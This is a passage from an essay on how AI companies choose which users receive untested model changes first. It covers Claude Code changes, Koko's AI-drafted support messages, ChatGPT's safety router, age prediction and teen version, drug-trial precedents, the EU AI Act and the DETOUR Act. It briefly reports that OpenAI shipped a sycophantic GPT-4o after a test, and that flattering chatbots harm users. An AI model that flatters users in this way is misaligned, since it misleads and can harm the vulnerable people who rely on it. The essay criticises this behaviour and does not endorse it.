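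Pinning an old version can leave users without security fixes. Someone who had stayed on the version from early March would have avoided all three faults, but would also have missed several of these fixes. On April 9, for example, Anthropic fixed an error that could let the program run arbitrary code without the user's permission. Pinning is safest when the company keeps adding security fixes to the old version. That takes work, which is one reason companies support old versions for a limited time.

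None of these controls lets users opt out of all experiments. Turning off telemetry, the usage data that the program sends to Anthropic, prevents some data collection, but until mid-April it also had an unadvertised drawback for subscribers. Anthropic kept their recently processed text ready for reuse for only five minutes instead of an hour, so returning to a task after a short break required more processing. Anthropic treated this as a bug and fixed it. A company that wanted people to choose freely whether to join tests would have to give those who declined the same service otherwise.

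### Whether payment creates a claim to a stable tool

Many who complained about these episodes assumed that people who pay $200 a month shouldn't be test subjects. ramoz wrote as a professional whose work depends on the tool, and at least one user lost about a day of work because he missed the change to the default effort.

Payment entitles people to what the company promised them. If Anthropic sells a setting called "high," then subscribers who select it should get high effort, whatever number the program sends. They can also reasonably expect the company not to make their answers worse in secret, because someone who thinks they are getting the full model may rely on its work more than they should.

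But it is less clear that Anthropic promises stability by selling a subscription. People subscribe to software partly because they expect it to improve, and Anthropic has to change Claude Code often to work with new models. Medium effort was also a reasonable compromise for people who disliked long waits, and a rule against ever changing defaults would have kept them on a setting that didn't suit them. No single default can suit every user, but Anthropic could have let each user choose a setting and then left it unchanged.

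The amount a user pays is also a poor measure of how much a change harms them. A Pro subscriber who depends on the tool for a small business may lose more from a bad week than a large company with other tools and engineers who can do without it. Protecting users according to what they pay would still favor the large company. Anthropic did roughly this in April, when it restored high effort for organizations before individuals on Pro.

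A better basis for the claim is that people have organized their work around the tool and can't see when it changes. This supports a right to notice, a way to keep the old behavior while finishing a project, and a setting that takes users out of experiments on the features they rely on most. It does not require Anthropic to maintain every old version indefinitely. The claim doesn't depend entirely on payment, because people can build their work around a free product too. Payment strengthens it because paying users have less reason to accept inconvenience in exchange for the service, and it provides a simple way to compensate them for some of what they lose.

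### Resetting the usage limits

When Anthropic published its findings on April 23, it also reset every subscriber's usage limits, so people who had used up their allowance could start again immediately. This is an unusually clear example of a company compensating the people harmed by a bad change. Subscribers did not have to apply or prove that they had lost anything, which matters when even the company needed weeks to work out which faults had affected whom.

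The reset suited one of the losses well, because the memory bug had probably used up some people's allowances too fast and the reset returned roughly what they had lost. But it came nearly two weeks after Anthropic fixed the bug. People who had just reached a limit received a full new allowance, while those whose limits were about to renew received almost nothing, even if the bug had interrupted their work for days in early April.

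The user who spent a day correcting poor output could do more work after the usage reset, but he still lost the day. A refund for a day of the most expensive subscription would be less than $7, far below what most programmers earn in a day. To compensate users fully, Anthropic would have to assess individual claims, many of which would be impossible to verify. Companies also usually exclude this kind of liability in their terms.

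The reset also left out some people who may have lost the most money. If the memory bug affected customers who ran Claude Code with an API key, they would have paid for the extra processing themselves, and Anthropic did not mention a credit for them in its announcement. The reset could not help anyone who had already canceled, either.

Anthropic decided on the reset after the faults had become public. Promising resets in advance would influence its decisions more, because the company would know before each release that it would have to compensate users for a bad change. It could also give people extra usage for joining a test, whether or not anything went wrong. Those whose plans shrank to 40 lines in March would then have received something for the inconvenience, and Anthropic would have had to tell them about the test to offer it.

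## Teenagers and people in crisis: whether to keep them out of early releases

A programmer can often check a chatbot's work by running the code. Someone who is thinking about suicide, or who is 13 years old, is less able to judge a bad reply and may be harmed more by it. A company could exclude such people from early releases, but some services serve only these groups, and doing so may only postpone the harm.

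### Koko's AI-drafted messages

Koko is a free service where people who are struggling exchange messages with anonymous volunteers. *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023) describes how, in October 2022, Koko let volunteers use GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to draft replies. Volunteers could send, edit or reject each draft. About 4,000 people received replies written at least partly by the model.

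Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, announced the results in January 2023 in a Twitter thread that began "We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people". Volunteers had used GPT-3 to help write about 30,000 messages. Recipients rated these significantly higher than messages people wrote alone, and response times fell by half.

Faster replies benefit people in distress, but they may also mean that volunteers were checking drafts less. Volunteers could discard weak drafts, so the ratings cover only the ones they chose to send. A high rating also doesn't show that the recipient was safer afterward.

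Accounts differ on what the recipients knew. Edwards, in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, wrote that Koko ran the test without telling them first. Morris told Gizmodo that Koko had explained it when people signed up and that each message carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot." He also called the dispute a misunderstanding and said he shouldn't have tried to discuss the experiment on Twitter. New Scientist changed its article, *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023), after Morris clarified some details.

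If Morris is right, Koko told its users more than Facebook told the people in its emotional contagion experiment. But a label on a message arrives too late for the recipient to ask for one written without AI. A notice at sign-up comes early enough, though someone looking for help may not read it carefully. The Belmont Report's standard would also have required Koko to explain the risks and let people decline. The medical ethicist Art Caplan, quoted in *Hidden use of ChatGPT in online mental health counseling raises ethical concerns*, thought the experiment was likely to set back the use of AI in mental health.

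In the United States, a small nonprofit can easily fall outside the Common Rule, as Facebook did, so Gizmodo was too broad when it wrote that researchers in academic or medical settings may not legally experiment on people without informed consent. A review board might have approved Koko's design, since a person had to approve each message. But it would probably have asked how volunteers should handle a draft to someone who was suicidal, and whether recipients could opt out.

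People come to Koko for emotional support, so it could not have started with less vulnerable users, but it could have started with those who agreed to try AI-assisted replies. The maker of a general chatbot can start with less vulnerable users, provided it can tell which users are vulnerable.

### Sending sensitive conversations to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. In OpenAI's tests, these slower models followed safety guidelines more consistently.

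By the end of that month the company was testing the router on live users. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said it covered "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder noted that this was a wider category than acute distress. The router handles each message separately, so a conversation can switch to a different model and back.

The router is prone to false alarms, as are OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in crisis. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 percent of messages, or 500 in every million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a router checks a million messages, catches 90 percent of those 500 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it will switch 450 messages correctly and nearly 10,000 by mistake. Even if it wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent, it would still switch about 1,000 by mistake.

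Users noticed the mistakes. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, one user wrote that a question about office politics at an imaginary company had triggered the router. The Decoder reported that people filled a later question-and-answer session with complaints about the router, and that minor things, such as venting, often seemed to trigger it. Paying users objected most to losing the model they had chosen. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, they could not turn the router off, and one complained of "silent overrides."

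The people the router missed would not have known that they qualified for a different model, so they had no reason to complain. Someone may reveal distress only gradually, or in separate conversations that each look harmless. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes how OpenAI addressed this in May 2026 with "safety summaries," short notes on earlier warning signs that the model can consult in later conversations. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

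The router was itself an untested change, and people in distress were among the first users it affected. OpenAI had good reason to expect better answers from the reasoning models, but someone who had been confiding in GPT-4o could suddenly get replies in a different tone. OpenAI had not published any measurement of how people in distress reacted to the switch.

### Estimating who is a teenager

In January 2026, OpenAI introduced a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to *Our approach to age prediction*, it uses the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and how its use changes. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics people discuss. When OpenAI is unsure, it applies the teenage restrictions. It also said it would learn which signals work by running the system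 on real accounts.

The system has at times mistaken teenagers for adults in about 12 percent of cases, and about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. At that rate, up to 12 million of them could get the adult version, though the number would be lower if many gave their real age. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

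ChatGPT's age detection also mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that this had happened to more than a few adult subscribers. They can lift the restrictions by giving Persona, an outside company, a live selfie or an official ID, depending on the country. OpenAI says it never receives the image and that Persona deletes it within seven days. Some users objected anyway, and one promised to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

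OpenAI could catch more teenagers by classing more doubtful accounts as underage, but it would also misjudge more adults. If it misjudged even 1 percent of 900 million adults, 9 million people would have to prove their age or accept the restrictions. OpenAI also shows no ads in accounts it believes belong to teenagers, so it loses some revenue with each account it classes as underage. That gives the company a small financial reason to prefer missing a teenager to misjudging an adult, although its stated policy favors the opposite error.

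### The teen version and its critics

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI gave these accounts their own version of ChatGPT, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. It restricts content about self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sex, encourages breaks, and guides students through homework instead of just giving answers. The model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

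Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, criticized OpenAI for keeping the safer version from adults and called the launch an admission that the company knows which features cause harm and leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. Some adults would reasonably find the safer version's limits patronizing, and novelists may need to write violent scenes. But the criticism is stronger for emotional dependence, which adults can develop too. An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager can keep the added protections by not correcting the mistake.

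The harshest assessment came in October, when *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, published it. The institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including some of the companies it evaluates. Its testers posed as teenagers on ChatGPT in July and early August, then ran the same prompts again after the launch. They used more than 4,000 prompts in all.

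ChatGPT refused sexual role play, and it more often told teenagers to talk to a trusted adult than it had before. But Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reported that replies to prompts that called for a crisis resource got worse. The share naming a hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent, and the share recommending a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68 to 58 percent. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made by the institute's standards.

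Parental alerts also failed to go off when testers on more than a dozen newly linked accounts talked for up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The four alerts testers did receive were all on accounts with weeks of conversations about such topics. In a separate test, they sent about 1,000 prompts in a week from accounts registered to adults, mentioning puberty and middle-school homework and eventually saying they were 13. OpenAI never moved those accounts to the teen version.

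In *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI said the testing did not reflect how the safeguards work in practice. Much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours, and age prediction can take up to two weeks. The company gives users some added protection in the meantime. It also said its own larger dataset showed more hotline information appearing to users under 18 during the period.

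Linking delays explain some of the missing alerts, but Fowler says others failed well after that window. The two-week period better explains the result of the age test, which lasted only one week, but two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old to be using the adult version. OpenAI's hotline figure is hard to interpret, since hotline information could appear more often just because more teenagers raised these subjects. The teen version may not have caused the decline in the institute's comparison, because OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's underlying models that August. Keeping a random half of teenage accounts on the old settings for a few weeks would have given a clearer answer.

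### When exclusion postpones the harm

Under the Belmont Report, researchers should choose adults before children, but testing a teen version on adults would reveal little about how teenagers respond. If a change is meant for everyone, the company can wait to give it to teenagers until adults have tried it, though that creates a different problem.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 1 million of whom are vulnerable to a new personality. It will seriously harm one in a thousand of those vulnerable users and nobody else. A test on a random 1 percent of all users would include 10,000 vulnerable people and harm about ten of them. Leaving vulnerable people out would spare those ten during the test, but the company would see no harm in the results. It would then launch the personality to everyone and harm about 1,000 people.

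Including vulnerable people in a test helps only if the company notices the ten cases of harm. It would be unlikely to notice them in data from all million participants. It would have a better chance if it looked at the 10,000 vulnerable users separately, but it would have to know who they are. A company that can identify vulnerable users well enough to exclude them can also study them well.

A company that tries to exclude teenagers but identifies them badly may still expose some of them to the risk, without learning how the change affects them. If 12 percent of ChatGPT's 100 million teenage users pass as adults, a test on a million supposed adults will include about 13,000 minors, and the company will count any harm to them as harm to adults.

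Exclusion also makes people wait longer for improvements. OpenAI's default model of October 2025 did far better than the August version in the company's tests on mental health. If OpenAI had watched other users for several months before giving people in crisis the new model, those people would have spent that time using the worse one.

### Children and pregnant women in drug trials

Drug regulators have dealt with this dilemma for more than sixty years. In the late 1950s, doctors found that the antibiotic chloramphenicol could kill newborns, whose livers clear it more slowly than adults' do. Around the same time, manufacturers sold thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness without showing it was safe in pregnancy, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects.

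Both disasters came from ordinary use rather than trials, but regulators and researchers became more reluctant to include children and pregnant women in trials. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised companies that early trials of most drugs should exclude even women who might become pregnant.

Doctors still had to treat these patients. They gave children drugs that companies had tested only on adults, often guessing the dose from body weight. The pediatrician Harry Shirkey called such children "therapeutic orphans." Doctors were in effect experimenting on them, and nobody recorded the results.

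The United States partly reversed course in the 1990s. The FDA withdrew its advice on women in 1993. In 1997 Congress offered companies six more months without competition if they studied a drug in children, and in 2003 it let the FDA require such studies. Companies usually study adults first, and the FDA can let them postpone the study in children until after the drug goes on sale.

Research on antidepressants showed that results from adults can miss harms to teenagers. In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4 percent of those taking the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2 percent of those taking a placebo, though none of them died by suicide. Later analysis found no such increase in adults over 24. Even a very large trial would have missed the effect if it had included only adults over 24.

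The reversal is less complete for pregnant women. The main trials of Covid-19 vaccines excluded them in 2020, so pregnant health workers had almost no data when they had to decide whether to get vaccinated. By the end of February 2021, more than 35,000 pregnant people had reported their vaccination to a US monitoring program, while the first trial designed for them had only just begun. The vaccines turned out to be safe in pregnancy, but many pregnant women had delayed vaccination, and Covid was more dangerous to them than to other women their age.

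Chatbots differ from drugs in ways that limit the comparison. A drug company can usually find out who is pregnant, but a chatbot company can seldom be sure who is in crisis. Most patients also know what they are taking, and a chatbot company may change its model again before anyone finishes a study. But it can withdraw a personality within a day, whereas the harm thalidomide caused was permanent.

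### How well simulated users predict real ones

A company can test a change without exposing anyone to it by using written or simulated conversations. OpenAI has worked with more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal replies and rated its models' replies. It tested its safety summaries on simulated high-risk conversations. In long conversations, safe replies rose by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not report whether people in real crises benefited as much.

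It did publish such a comparison for the October 2025 model. The offline figures below come from its scores on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each type. The live figures are its estimates from actual use.

| Type of conversation | Fall in bad replies, offline | Fall in bad replies, live |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | About 90% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | About 60% | 65% |
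| Emotional reliance | About 95% | About 80% |

The offline tests correctly predicted a large improvement in all three areas but overstated it in two. OpenAI judged both kinds of conversation by its own definitions of a bad reply, so any bad replies those definitions missed would go uncounted in both columns. Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

Testing a model on fixed conversations doesn't show what the person would have written next. A company can have another language model play the user, but simulated users behave differently from people. In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and had some of them consult a chatbot. The models on their own named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer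 than 35 percent, no better than people without a chatbot. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

The models in that study, including GPT-4o, are now old. But some failures happened because people left out important symptoms or misunderstood the advice, which a better model can only partly correct. Someone in a mental health crisis may be even less likely to describe it clearly. Results from simulated users also depend on which model plays the user. In a 2026 study by Preethi Seshadri and colleagues, changing that model shifted an AI agent's success rate at customer service tasks by up to 9 percentage points.

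Human testers have related limits. Common Sense Media's testers could write what a troubled 13-year-old might write, but they couldn't give a new account the months of history that OpenAI's systems partly rely on. They also didn't act on the advice they received.

Testing on simulated users is most useful for rejecting bad versions, because a good result shows only that the model gives acceptable replies to the kinds of people the company's staff thought to simulate. If a model encourages a simulated user's delusions, the company can fix it before any real person uses it.

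### Volunteers under clinical supervision

The next step could be to test a new version with adults who have been through a crisis and agree to take part with a clinician's help. Someone who has recovered from psychosis may recognize a reply that would once have fed her delusions, even if it looks harmless to an engineer. The clinician could read the conversations daily, ask how the volunteer is sleeping, and stop the test if needed.

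In a trial published in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth tested a therapy chatbot called Therabot with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when a reply was inappropriate or someone seemed at risk. Symptoms improved more among those who had the chatbot than among those on a waiting list. But even with this supervision, the researchers excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic, for whom a bad reply would be most dangerous.

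A few hundred volunteers are too few to reveal a harm that affects one user in 10,000, but they may be enough to reveal one that is common among people with their condition. The company would also learn from interviews as well as clicks. It would learn less about people who are in crisis now and have no clinician. It would have to pay volunteers for their time, but not so much that someone who needs the money ignores the danger.

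A test with teenagers would need their parents' agreement as well as their own, so families who have linked their accounts would be a natural group to ask. However, teenagers with attentive parents probably have more support than most.

### Later exposure with closer monitoring

Eventually a new model has to reach people who never volunteered to test it. A company with a safety router could delay this by keeping sensitive conversations on the old model while all others move to the new one. It could then move a small share of the sensitive conversations to the new model, have clinicians review samples of the replies, and return those conversations to the old model if the replies got worse. People who are vulnerable but show no sign of it would still get the new model at once.

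Some users would reasonably object to strangers reading their most private messages. The company could remove names and limit who has access, but text about a crisis often identifies its author. The company could reduce the intrusion by asking people, when they are well, whether clinicians may review their conversations if they later show signs of distress.

Early counts can also overstate a risk. In 2018, researchers in Botswana found a serious defect of the brain or spine in 4 of 426 babies whose mothers were taking the HIV drug dolutegravir at conception, several times the usual rate. Health authorities advised caution. As the researchers followed more births, the rate fell to about 2 in 1,000, close to that for other HIV drugs, and the World Health Organization recommended dolutegravir for women too. The warning was reasonable, but permanently banning the drug after four cases would have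 denied many women an effective treatment.

A chatbot company would also need a deadline for finishing the work. The FDA sets one when it lets a drug company postpone studying a drug in children. Without a deadline, a company that keeps teenagers or people in crisis on an old model "for now" has little commercial reason to find out whether the new model is safe for them.

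## What the law requires before companies test on users

Chatbot companies have no deadline like the FDA's, and the Common Rule does not cover most tests that companies run at their own expense. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, has detailed rules for testing AI on the public. Its Articles 60 and 61 require much of what Facebook's critics wanted, including consent and outside approval. But these articles cover few products and will rarely apply to a change in a chatbot's personality.

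### What Articles 60 and 61 require

The European Union's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk and lists many of them in Annex III. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) gives biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment as examples. Once the Act's high-risk requirements apply, a company will have to meet them before it can sell such a system. Article 60 lets the company test the system on real people first, under conditions set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*.

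Before the test, the company must submit a testing plan to the regulator in the country where it wants to run it. The plan must describe the test's aims, methods, duration and location, and the people it will be run on. If the regulator doesn't answer within 30 days, the company can usually treat the plan as approved, although some countries' laws may require an explicit answer. The company must also register the test in an EU database. The test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the regulator and explains why.

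Everyone in the test must freely give informed consent beforehand. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, the company must first explain the purpose of the test, how long each person will take part, how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded, and the right to refuse or leave. It must also document the consent and give each person a copy. Facebook's claim that users had consented by accepting its data policy would fail this standard. Article 61 is weaker than the Belmont Report in one respect, because its list of what the company must tell people includes any "possible inconvenience" but does not mention risk.

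People can leave a test at any time without giving a reason or losing anything, and can ask the company to delete their personal data. The police can run a test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that the test has no negative effect on the subjects and their data is deleted afterward.

The article requires that people who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability be "appropriately protected." It doesn't say whether this means excluding them, monitoring them more closely or testing on adults first, so the answer depends largely on the regulator who reviews the plan. Because the rule mentions only age and disability, someone in a temporary crisis might not count as vulnerable.

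The company must also be able to reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides. This requirement works for a hiring tool, since a person can reconsider an applicant whom the software rejected. It works less well for a chatbot, since the company can't undo a decision that a user made because the chatbot praised the idea.

Qualified people must oversee the test, and regulators can inspect it unannounced. The company must report any serious incident. It must also fix the problem immediately, or else suspend or end the test. It is liable under ordinary liability law for any damage the test causes.

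### Why a personality update falls outside them

The model behind a general chatbot could become part of a high-risk system if a company sold it for interviewing job applicants or grading students. Having many users does not by itself make the chatbot high-risk, and neither does a change that makes ChatGPT warmer for everyone.

Article 60 also covers tests before a system goes on the market, while companies usually change the personality of a chatbot that is already on it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, the Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing meant to gather data and verify that a system meets the Act's requirements. Companies usually test personality changes for other reasons, such as to learn whether users prefer a warmer chatbot.

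These limits make sense because Article 60 is a permission. It lets a company test an unfinished high-risk system on people without this counting as a sale or launch, provided the company gets consent and approval. A chatbot company that can already launch a new personality to everyone doesn't need the permission, so it doesn't have to meet those conditions.

The European Union's AI Act still bans manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm, whether a company is testing or launching, and European data protection law still governs the personal data that a company collects in a test. But neither requires the company to ask people before giving them a model with a new personality, or specifies which people should get it first.

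### What changed in 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act. The amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends Article 60 to high-risk AI in several kinds of regulated product, including medical devices. A company developing a chatbot to treat depression could therefore fall under it, if the chatbot counts as a high-risk medical device. A new Article 60a lets countries allow similar tests of AI in products such as cars and aircraft. Those tests also need consent, but the new article omits Article 60's rule that outputs must be reversible, perhaps because actions such as braking can't be undone.

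The amendments left Article 61 unchanged and kept August 2, 2026, as the start date for both articles. But they postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

Until December 2027, a company can apparently start selling a hiring tool without meeting the postponed requirements, though discrimination and data protection law still apply. The Act requires more if the company first tests the tool on applicants under Article 60, because it then needs a plan, approval and every participant's consent. A tool already on the market by December 2027 will have to meet the postponed requirements only if its design later changes significantly, though public authorities have a separate deadline.

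### The DETOUR Act

In the United States, the closest equivalent is the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act, a bill that never passed. Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced it in April 2019. Warner had asked the FTC in 2014 to investigate Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, according to Augusta Free Press' *Senators introduce bill to ban manipulative dark patterns*. The bill mainly targeted dark patterns, designs that trick people into choices they would not otherwise make. Warner complained of the "tricks and tools" that platforms use to get people's personal data, as Fortune (2019) reported. The senators introduced new versions in 2021 and 2023. AGORA's *DETOUR Act* lists the 2023 version as defunct.

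The bill would cover online services with more than 100 million authenticated users in any 30-day period. ChatGPT would probably qualify, since it has more than a billion weekly users, although the bill doesn't define "authenticated." A company would need each participant's consent before dividing users into groups for an experiment, and accepting the terms of service would not count as consent. At least every 90 days, it would have to tell participants what the research was for, and tell the public about any experiments meant to increase engagement or sales.

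The U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2023) would also require the company to have a review board with the power to approve, change or reject experiments. The board would be independent in name, but the company would appoint it. To limit this conflict of interest, the company would have to give the FTC the board members' names, résumés and pay, and the FTC would have to write rules protecting boards from company influence.

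The U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2021) defines an experiment as any study of people's observable actions, or of mental states inferred from their behavior. The 2023 version narrows the definition to research with interventions designed to "alter or manipulate the emotions of users."

Under the 2023 version, anyone under 17 also cannot give the required consent, and their parents cannot give it for them. A company could therefore never include them in an experiment of this kind. This would protect them from being test subjects, but it would also prevent the company from testing which of two personalities is safer for 15-year-olds.

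### Whether the bill would discourage the wrong thing

American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* objected that the 2019 version would cover ordinary A/B tests, of which Google ran 7,000 in 2011. Platforms constantly test small changes to their spam filters, for example, and announcing each one could help spammers get around them. The 2023 version largely answers this objection by limiting the bill to emotions.

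A deeper objection is that the bill regulates tests but leaves most untested launches alone. Suppose a company wants to learn whether a very affectionate chatbot makes lonely people lonelier. It needs their consent and its board's approval to give the new version to half of them and compare the two groups, but not to give it to all of them and never check. Meyer's argument that such a test can be better for users than the launch is especially strong here, because the company would have a legal reason to avoid learning about the harm. Dickinson (2024) argues more broadly in *The Patterns of Digital Deception* that laws restricting digital tools impede good uses along with bad ones. He would rather strengthen enforcement against deception itself by combining private lawsuits with government action.

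The best reply is that companies also use tests to find out how to influence people. A company that tests fifty personalities and keeps the one people return to most often will probably find the most habit-forming one, which it would be unlikely to find by guessing. Caesars learned from a test that gamblers would tolerate worse odds, and OpenAI chose its sycophantic version of GPT-4o partly because it did well in a test. Restricting such experiments can therefore prevent some harmful launches. The bill also prohibits a few designs, tested or not, including interfaces aimed at children or teenagers that encourage compulsive use.

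This reply is convincing for tests meant to find ways to increase use, but not for tests meant to find harm, and the bill treats them alike if both involve users' emotions. A law could avoid the problem by requiring a board to review any major change in a chatbot's personality, whether the company planned to study the change or just release it, but neither the 2021 nor the 2023 version of the bill does this.

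### State laws on frontier models and companion chatbots

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, regulate developers of frontier models. These are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Both laws require a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025; Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

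A large enough change in behavior could trigger this duty. In New York, a developer's published safety framework covers how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A few new lines in a system prompt would probably not qualify. California's version of the report covers matters such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, according to ZwillGen. Even when a company must publish a report, that duty does not determine which users receive the model first or require the company to ask them.

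These laws also focus on a different kind of risk. Goodwin explains that California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A flattering chatbot could seriously harm a thousand people in separate conversations without meeting that definition.

New York and California each have a law specifically for companion chatbots, which can keep up a humanlike relationship with a user. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts and to disclose in certain circumstances that the chatbot is not human. California's law also requires companies to give users they know are minors regular reminders to take a break. Companies must provide these protections whichever version of the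 chatbot a user has. But as enacted, neither law requires a company to test a new personality, announce it or choose its first users in any particular way.

### A warmer personality for 1 percent of users

Suppose a company whose chatbot has 500 million adult users gives a random 1 percent of them a version with a warmer personality for two weeks. It compares these 5 million people's ratings and how often they return with those of another 5 million who keep the old version. The table shows what each set of rules would require. It also includes an unreleased high-risk system, such as a chatbot that interviews job applicants, to show what the AI Act would require if Article 60 did apply.

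| | AI Act: ordinary chatbot | AI Act: unreleased high-risk system | DETOUR Act, 2021 | DETOUR Act, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do the testing rules apply? | No | Yes, if the test checks compliance with the Act | Yes | Only if the company designed the warmth to alter users' emotions |
| Whose consent? | Nobody's | Everyone in the test | Both groups | Both groups |
| Who approves the test? | Nobody | The regulator | The company's review board | The company's review board |
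| Can people leave the test? | No guaranteed right | Yes, at any time | No explicit right after consenting | Yes, at any time |

The table's first column describes what a company can now do in Europe, subject to the general rules on manipulation and personal data. For the high-risk system, the company might wait up to 30 days for approval of a 14-day test.

Under the 2021 bill, the test would clearly be an experiment, because the company is studying what people do. The company would also have to ask the comparison group for consent, since it assigned them to that group for research. If one person in five agreed, the company would have to ask 50 million people to fill both groups, and the results might not hold for those who refused.

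The 2023 bill would leave more room for argument. The test would almost certainly count if the company had written in its own documents that the new personality should make people feel cared for. If the stated aim was to make replies more pleasant to read, the company could claim that it was studying preferences. The bill would give companies a reason to describe their aims carefully, and a review board might never hear about a test that a company had classified as a matter of style.

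Under the 2023 bill, the company could also avoid asking for consent by giving the warmer personality to all 500 million users at once, because it would not be dividing them into groups. If it then studied how their feelings changed, the bill would still require disclosure and the board's approval. If it studied nothing, it would not need the board's approval either. The company could also release the personality only to free users, or only in India, without asking for consent, as long as it did so for a reason other than research.

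## Five rules for choosing who goes first, compared across the cases

The law leaves companies largely free to decide who gets a new AI personality first. Companies and researchers have chosen in very different ways.

| Case and people exposed | How they were chosen | Did they know? | Could they leave? | Who gained? | Who noticed harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, 2012: 689,003 users | At random | No | Only by giving up Facebook | The researchers and Facebook | Nobody could, because the researchers measured only words |
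| Sydney before its US launch: Bing users in India | By country | No | By using another search engine | Microsoft, and users who liked having it early | Users, whose complaints Microsoft overlooked |
| Koko, 2022: about 4,000 people seeking support | They used the service | Disputed | Unclear | Perhaps the recipients, who got faster replies | Nobody measured it |
| Zurich's Reddit experiment, 2024–25: members of one forum | They posted there | No | Not knowingly | The researchers | Moderators and members, once they were told |
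| GPT-4o update, April 2025: a test group, then everyone | By A/B test, then by default | Not about the flattery | They could not keep the old version | OpenAI, through more return visits | Some staff beforehand, then the public |
| GPT-4o's withdrawal, August 2025: free users and most subscribers | By plan | Only when it happened | Within days, if they paid | People whom GPT-5 served better | Users who protested |
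| Claude Code's shorter plans, March 2026: thousands of users | By A/B test | No | No | Nobody, as it turned out | A developer whose plans had shrunk |
| ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026: accounts that seemed to belong to minors | By stated or estimated age | Mostly | Adults could, by proving their age | Teenagers, in part | Outside testers posing as teenagers |

In all eight cases, the organization's own measurements did not reveal the harm. The choice of first users therefore affects whether anyone can notice a problem and whether the company will listen, as well as who bears the risk.

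A company could defend its choice of first users with one of five rules. It could choose people at random, take volunteers, start with the people who made the change, start with those who stand to gain from it, or start with those best able to bear the harm.

### Choosing at random

If every user has the same chance of going first, nobody can complain that the company singled them out. The company can't quietly choose people who are poor or far away, and its findings should apply to its users in general. Facebook's experiment is the clearest example, since no group of its English-language users bore more of the risk than another.

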